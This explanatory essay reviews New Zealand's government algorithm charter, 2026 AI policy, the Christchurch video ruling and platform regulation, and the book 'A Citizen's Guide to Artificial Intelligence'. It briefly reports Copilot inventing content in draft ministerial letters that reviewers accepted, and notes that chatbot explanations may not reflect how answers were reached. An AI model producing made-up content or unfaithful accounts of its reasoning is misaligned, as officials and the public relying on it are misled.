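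The reviewers found almost universal support for the charter, and some progress. Agencies had listed their algorithms, rated the risks and, in some cases, set up ethics committees. Data teams had found it easier to raise concerns with senior managers. However, most agencies still had much left to do, and the reviewers could not always tell whether the charter had caused a change. Many agencies were unsure what counted as an algorithm, and most found the risk matrix too simple. Some lacked the expertise to measure bias. The few experts on Māori data received requests from everyone.

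Although the charter's voluntary nature was outside the review's scope, the reviewers wrote that its light regulation limited how far it could reassure the public. They suggested that the government consider an oversight body and develop a public register, updated every year. Some of the experts they interviewed proposed non-binding audits, like those Archives New Zealand conducts of agencies' record-keeping.

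Little of this had happened by March 2026, when Bocacao, Knott and Lensen assessed the charter in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (2026). They sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and judged two complete, a better method of assessing risk and a forum where agencies share experience. They found some progress on two more, mostly through the efforts of others, and no public evidence of progress on public participation, the oversight body or the register. Officials had, however, promised a central AI register by 2027. The government had also appointed an expert panel on AI but given it no oversight powers.

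Their most damaging finding is that no agency had published a completed algorithmic impact assessment more than two years after officials released a toolkit for doing one in December 2023. The toolkit starts with a test of whether an algorithm matters enough to need a full risk analysis, then guides agencies through that analysis. Agencies may have completed some assessments privately, and they have released other assessments on request, but outsiders cannot use an unpublished assessment to judge an algorithm. The authors also searched each signatory's website for the word "algorithm" in December 2025 and found only one agency-wide list, from the Ministry of Justice. That search could have missed some lists, though it is roughly what an interested member of the public would try.

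### Whether existing law is enough

Bocacao and colleagues argued that the right laws for government's own use of AI already exist, and that agencies need better guidance on following them. They did not call for a regulator. They relied chiefly on the Official Information Act, which provides the right to reasons and also lets anyone request the internal rules an agency uses to make decisions. In their view, an approximate or after-the-fact account does not count as reasons, so an agency cannot leave a decision about someone to a system that cannot explain it faithfully. This is stricter than the 2019 report, which accepted explaining a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. The Ombudsman and the courts can step in if an agency breaks the law.

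The authors object that different officials publish overlapping guidance on data, digital systems and security. They would combine the technical parts into one AI manual, modelled on the government's information security manual. An agency could depart from a recommended safeguard if it recorded the departure and accepted the remaining risk. The authors would also encourage agencies to publish their assessments on data.govt.nz, which would create a basic register at little cost. Agencies that published nothing would look badly run, which would give them a reason to improve.

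Alistair Knott is an author of both the 2026 paper and the 2019 report. Both texts favour a register, and the 2019 team also wanted government to make full use of existing law before passing more. But the 2026 paper leaves out the regulator that could refuse permission, and doesn't explain why the earlier case for it was wrong. This is weak evidence that Knott has changed his mind, because the paper summarises Bocacao's master's thesis and often uses "I". Bocacao works at ACC, a large user of algorithms. Liddicoat had no part in the 2026 paper.

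The 2019 argument still seems right. The right to request an agency's rules helps because a journalist or researcher can use it without having suffered any harm. But the rules don't show how often a model is wrong about Māori or women, and ACC refused in 2022 to collate all its modelling rules, which suggests that even the rules can be hard to get. There is also little reason to expect concern for their reputation to keep agencies accountable, because they have been free to publish their assessments since 2023 and have not.

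Canada has a stronger rule that does not need a new regulator. A government directive requires federal agencies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems and publish the results. The government has reviewed it four times, twice since ChatGPT appeared. A similar duty in New Zealand would solve much of the publication problem, but it would not give anyone outside the agency the power to stop a bad model.

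### Government policy in late 2026

Current policy still depends mostly on guidance. The Public Service AI Framework, from the government's chief digital officer, sets out a vision and principles for agencies. Separate guidance covers generative AI. Bocacao and colleagues considered the framework a sound strategy but noted that it does not tell agencies how to implement it. The framework fits the coalition government's "light touch" approach, which relies on existing law and voluntary guidance instead of a new AI statute.

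There is a reasonable case for this. General laws still apply when the technology changes, and agencies can take more care over a benefit decision than over a meeting summary. Heavy rules might also deter staff from using tools that would improve public services. In February 2025 Judith Collins, the minister responsible for digitising government, told chief executives she wanted the public service to "embrace the potential of AI".

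The approach depends on agencies having the staff and the will to check their own tools, and both are in doubt. In May 2026 the government announced that it would cut 8,700 public sector jobs. Officials had urged ministers to back much more aggressive use of AI, according to RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026).

Agencies can abandon their internal rules. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment stopped work on an AI policy in March 2026, Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*. Almost 90 submissions from staff and their union had raised concerns, including about risk assessment and Māori data sovereignty. The ministry said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

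In the same month, seven of its staff tried using Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters. Copilot made some things up, yet most reviewers accepted the first draft or changed little. The trial's assessment still relied on human review to limit the risk. The trial was tiny, and a poor letter does less harm than a wrong decision on a benefit, but the reviewers showed the complacency that the Otago team had warned about.

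In September 2026, academics in computing and law called for a national AI office or institute, Mitchell (2026) reported in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*. Mitchell quoted Andrew Lensen, the third author of the March paper. The call is consistent with that paper, which defends existing law only for government's own systems and supports more regulation of AI's wider harms.

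The Labour Party promised an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). The office would coordinate policy and develop standards, while an online safety regulator would advise on emerging issues. Labour also promised the public service "clear expectations" on human oversight, accountability and privacy. RNZ mentions no power to refuse an agency's algorithm, so the plan seems closer to the guidance-only body that the Otago team considered than to the regulator the team preferred.

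The election has not settled the matter. The ruling coalition fell short of a majority in the final count of 27 November (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026), and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office. Talks have begun, but Oliver (*Kingmaker or spoiler?*, 2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year.

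## Social media algorithms and a guide to AI for citizens

The Otago team had started with government partly because many of the issues raised by Facebook and Google need international agreements. Liddicoat took up that harder problem in the New Zealand chapter of the Association for Progressive Communications' *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a collection of 40 country reports on AI and human rights. In the chapter's title, she asks whether there is "a need for regulations to control harmful content". The chapter carries the Otago project's name, but she wrote it without her colleagues, so it is the best evidence of her own views on algorithms.

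### The Christchurch video and the censor's ruling

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed the attack live on Facebook. According to Liddicoat, Facebook removed the original footage within 27 minutes of its upload, after about 4,000 views. By then users had copied it to other sites, including 4chan and 8chan. In the first 24 hours platforms removed 1.5 million copies, while users uploaded a new one to YouTube every second. Many people, including Liddicoat, saw the video without meaning to.

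New Zealand already had a law for such material, the Films, Videos and Publications Classification Act 1993, under which a chief censor classifies publications by the harm they might cause. The censor, David Shanks, ruled the video "objectionable", which made it a crime to possess or distribute it. He distinguished it from hate speech, which may be legal even if most people reject it, because the video's maker intended it to inspire more murders. He considered the restriction a justified limit on free expression under the Bill of Rights Act. Reporters, researchers and academics could apply for permission to hold a copy. Shanks also ruled the attacker's manifesto objectionable, but without a tailored exception for journalists or researchers.

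The ruling applied from the moment the video was made, so people who had already downloaded it possessed illegal material, which officials told them to destroy. Liddicoat did not discuss whether this was fair to people who had shared the video before the ruling. That is a surprising omission for a human-rights lawyer, because people should normally be able to find out that something is a crime before they do it.

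She did use the retrospective effect to defend some of the country's internet providers. They had blocked sites carrying the video on the day of the attack, three days before Shanks ruled. Critics objected that no law authorised the blocking. Liddicoat replied that the providers had taken a risk, but the ruling meant they had not acted unlawfully. She accepted that the criticism might have been more valid if Shanks had decided the other way.

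This only partly answers the critics. The providers could not know what the censor would decide, so by her reasoning the lawfulness of the block depended on a later decision. The critics worried that private companies were deciding what the public could see, and that concern remains even if the companies guess correctly. Faster official decisions would help more, and in 2021 Parliament gave the chief censor the power to make urgent interim classifications.

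Liddicoat concluded that prompt classification had "enabled take-down of online content according to the rule of law". Her chronology only partly supports this. The platforms removed those 1.5 million copies within a day, but the censor ruled after three days, so the companies must have acted on their own judgement. The ruling helped with later copies and with prosecutions.

### The case for regulating social media

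Two months after the attack, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and online companies. Ardern had told Parliament that a social media platform was "the publisher. Not just the postman." The companies agreed to review algorithms that may drive users towards terrorist content or amplify it, and to make changes where this happens. They could report on this work without revealing trade secrets.

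Liddicoat's position had a legal part and a political part. Legally, she argued that civil society should support action on specific types of harmful content, such as terrorist material, rather than reject content regulation outright. International human rights standards would provide the framework for balancing free expression against other rights. She recognised that definitions are difficult, since a broad ban on "terrorist" content might remove lawful material such as evidence of war crimes. Her working example is Shanks's ruling, which concerned one publication, gave reasons, allowed exceptions and was open to review.

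Engineers, companies, governments and civil society groups have long cooperated to set technical rules for the internet, such as those for domain names. Liddicoat had spent much of her career in that system, and her earlier writing on internet rights had warned about state censorship. Now she raised the political question of whether cooperation was "really working" for social media, or whether regulation had become "the only realistic option".

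She quoted two people from the same community who favoured regulation. Jay Daley argued that social media platforms "are not the internet", because their rules do not come from a cooperative process and they had failed to enforce even their own standards. Jordan Carter, then chief executive of InternetNZ, criticised the "cyber-libertarian" assumption that government is always bad. He said that societies have always regulated the media and the public square, and he saw no obvious reason to exempt platforms.

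Liddicoat seems sympathetic to both men, but she left her question open. She and her colleagues had been more definite about government algorithms a few months earlier, when they proposed a regulator.

### Objections and action steps

Liddicoat also reported the arguments against trying to suppress the video. Some people compared this effort to "whack-a-mole", because new copies would always appear elsewhere. Small edits could stop software from recognising a copy, and a ban might push the video onto the dark web. Some Muslims wanted to watch it to find out whether relatives had survived. The Free Speech Coalition attacked the ruling on the manifesto, arguing that New Zealanders needed to understand how evil expresses itself.

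Filters also block harmless content. Facebook kept blocking posts by Good Bitches Baking, a charity that gives home baking to people in difficulty, because of its name. A working group of the AI Forum, the industry body, noted that a company could filter uploads, search results or social media feeds, and would have to automate some of the filtering. Someone must choose whether the filter should err towards accepting or blocking content.

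The choice matters because illegal videos are rare. Suppose a platform receives 10 million videos in a day, of which 1,000 are copies of the attack. A filter that catches 99% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other videos would remove 990 copies and about 10,000 lawful videos. A stricter threshold would remove fewer lawful videos but miss more copies. Staff could check every flagged video, but that would take time, and the attack video spread within minutes.

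Others disagreed that the effort was futile, because platforms already use algorithms to choose what people see and can redesign those algorithms. A company can reduce the number of people who come across the video without finding every copy. The AI Forum's group thought that "small changes to feed recommendation algorithms could potentially have large effects", including on the "filter bubbles" that lead people to extremist politics. Some also saw a privacy issue, since an algorithm that showed the video to people who did not want to see it interfered with their right to be let alone.

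This reply largely refutes the claim of futility, but it also shows a limit in Liddicoat's approach. A platform can use a legal classification to identify which video to remove, but not to decide what to do with thousands of lawful posts that may gradually lead someone towards extremism. Those posts are the main concern with recommendation algorithms. She called for more research on how to classify content and what rules to apply to it.

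The chapter ends with five action steps for civil society:

- Encourage public discussion of AI, with case studies that explain the human rights issues.
- Bring technical, philosophical, legal and other approaches together.
- Give civil society, academic and technical views equal weight with those of government and business.
- Keep dealing with specific types of harmful content according to law, instead of rejecting all content regulation.
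- Develop research on the rights and ethical issues in building AI tools, such as the choice of classifiers and the use of diverse training data.

Only the fourth supports one side of the argument over regulation. The others concern research and participation, and a platform could welcome them all without changing its algorithms.

### What became of the Call's work on algorithms

Liddicoat thought in 2019 that it was too early to tell whether the Call would have a lasting effect. Its main project on recommendation systems, the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, began in September 2022. RNZ (2022) reported that New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft backed it and that Facebook and Google did not. The non-profit OpenMined supplied software that lets outside researchers analyse a company's data without receiving a copy. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure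 & Private Auditing* describes a second tool that protects individual users' privacy in the results.

The first project ended in November 2023. It gave four outside researchers access to systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, according to *OpenMined*, a page on the British government's website. LinkedIn let researchers query about 70 million rows of data, OpenDP reported. This shows that outsiders can study a recommendation system while the company keeps its data, which is real progress. But LinkedIn is a much less obvious place to study radicalisation than Facebook, which the attacker had used, or Google's YouTube, where copies had spread widely.

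Participants still hoped to turn the project into a global research network, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025). By April 2026, when nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the past year, attention was shifting to AI more broadly. Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026) asked in the title of an article, *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*

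### A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence

Liddicoat's first action step was to improve public understanding of AI, and she next contributed to a book with that purpose, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, which MIT Press published in 2021. All five members of the Otago team wrote it with John Danaher and Merel Noorman (Zerilli, Danaher and colleagues, 2021). The title page lists "John Zerilli, with" the other six, which suggests that he led the writing. It does not show who wrote which chapter, so no chapter can be credited to Liddicoat.

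*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (Penguin Australia, 2025) is intended for people whom algorithms may affect as customers, tenants, patients, prisoners or voters, according to the publisher's description. After an introduction to machine learning, the chapters cover transparency, bias, responsibility and liability, control, privacy, autonomy, government, employment, and regulation. Like the 2019 report, the book is mostly about predictive models. It adds subjects that were less relevant to a report on government, such as targeted political advertising and who should pay when a machine causes harm.

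The liability chapter uses an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship in a storm. He is responsible in several senses, because he helped cause the loss, failed in the duties of his post and is criminally liable. With a self-driving car, these senses need not all apply to the same person. Many programmers contribute to the system, and it may be unfair to blame any one of them for a crash. The chapter discusses this "responsibility gap" and whether an AI system could itself be responsible. The gap is narrower in law than in morals, since a company can be liable even if no individual is at fault.

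### Privacy, government and oversight in the book

On privacy, the authors ask whether there should be limits on what a system may infer about people. A shop might work out from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant before she has told her family. In some countries, a correct guess about a person's sexual orientation could lead to persecution. The 2019 report had raised the problem of inferred data, but mainly for government agencies. The book applies it to companies too, which can use inferences to sell things and influence choices. Consent offers little protection because people cannot easily foresee what a company will learn by combining harmless facts.

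The chapter on government describes a trade-off between efficiency and legitimacy. Algorithms may help agencies work faster, but they can also move power away from elected representatives. Reimer (2021), who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, mentioned the controversy over British school grades in this context. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust teachers' predicted grades, and the government abandoned the results after protests. The 2019 report treated the transfer of power chiefly as a legal problem of officials improperly delegating decisions. The book adds the democratic problem, which can remain even if a statute permits the delegation.

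The final chapter considers a new national agency for AI, comparable to the United States' medicines regulator. The agency would have a broader remit than the regulator proposed in 2019, because it would also cover private uses. It would be harder to design, because one body would need to understand everything from loan applications to self-driving cars. The chapter also discusses AI as a tool for regulators.

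### Reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Reimer praised its clarity and thought it should be widely read. Rao (2021) called it thoroughly researched and timely in *Friend or foe?*, a review for *Physics World*. The Popular Science Books reviewer found it balanced and recommended it to people in government (*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

Reviewers were less sure that the book suits ordinary citizens. Popular Science Books' reviewer found it "a bit of a trudge" in places, and Rao warned that it is "not a brisk read" and described its accounts of legal processes as excruciatingly detailed. The publisher's publicity omits these remarks. Penguin Random House's list of praise for *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* quotes Reimer's review twice, under two different names, so there seems to be slightly more praise than there is.

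Reimer made the most serious criticism, that the book is uneven and covers too much in too little depth. He thought the government chapter tended to identify a problem, give case studies and conclude that society should think carefully. He wanted it to address whether an AI system can have legitimate authority of its own, which seems fair, since the chapter is about legitimacy.

Reviewers disagreed about transparency. The authors build on the 2019 report's point that people are opaque too, and argue for holding humans and machines to the same standard. Popular Science Books' reviewer thought this very important. Rao was largely unconvinced, because judges often explain their verdicts. An appeal court can test whether a judge's stated reasons support the result, even if, as the authors could answer, those may not be the real reasons. People can also design software to be easier to inspect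 than a brain. A higher standard for machines is therefore reasonable where engineers can meet it without losing much accuracy.

### What generative AI has overtaken

The book appeared before chatbots that write fluent text were in everyday use. The paperback MIT Press issued in December 2025 has 232 pages, the same as the hardback, so the authors probably did not revise it much. Rao began his 2021 review with a film scene in which a detective asks whether a robot can write a symphony, then explained that the book was about more modest tools. Software that composes music and makes pictures is now common, and new readers will not find a full treatment of it in the book.

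The discussion of control has dated most. When Zerilli (2021) presented the book at the Cambridge Festival, he dismissed runaway superintelligence as a distraction and wrote that the real problem was people surrendering control to machines "too stupid to handle the tasks they're charged with". AI agents can now do long, difficult tasks, so controlling very capable systems is a practical problem too. Even in 2021, the phrase fitted badly with the Otago team's warnings about automation complacency, which have dated less.

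The measures of accuracy and fairness still work for tools that predict a known kind of outcome, such as reoffending, but they are harder to apply to generated text. An agency can count how many people a risk score wrongly labelled as dangerous, but a letter drafted by a chatbot has no single correct version, and it may be polite and mostly accurate but wrong about one important fact. People used to worry that neural networks' outputs came without explanations. Chatbots readily generate explanations, but these may have little to do with how the chatbot reached its answer.
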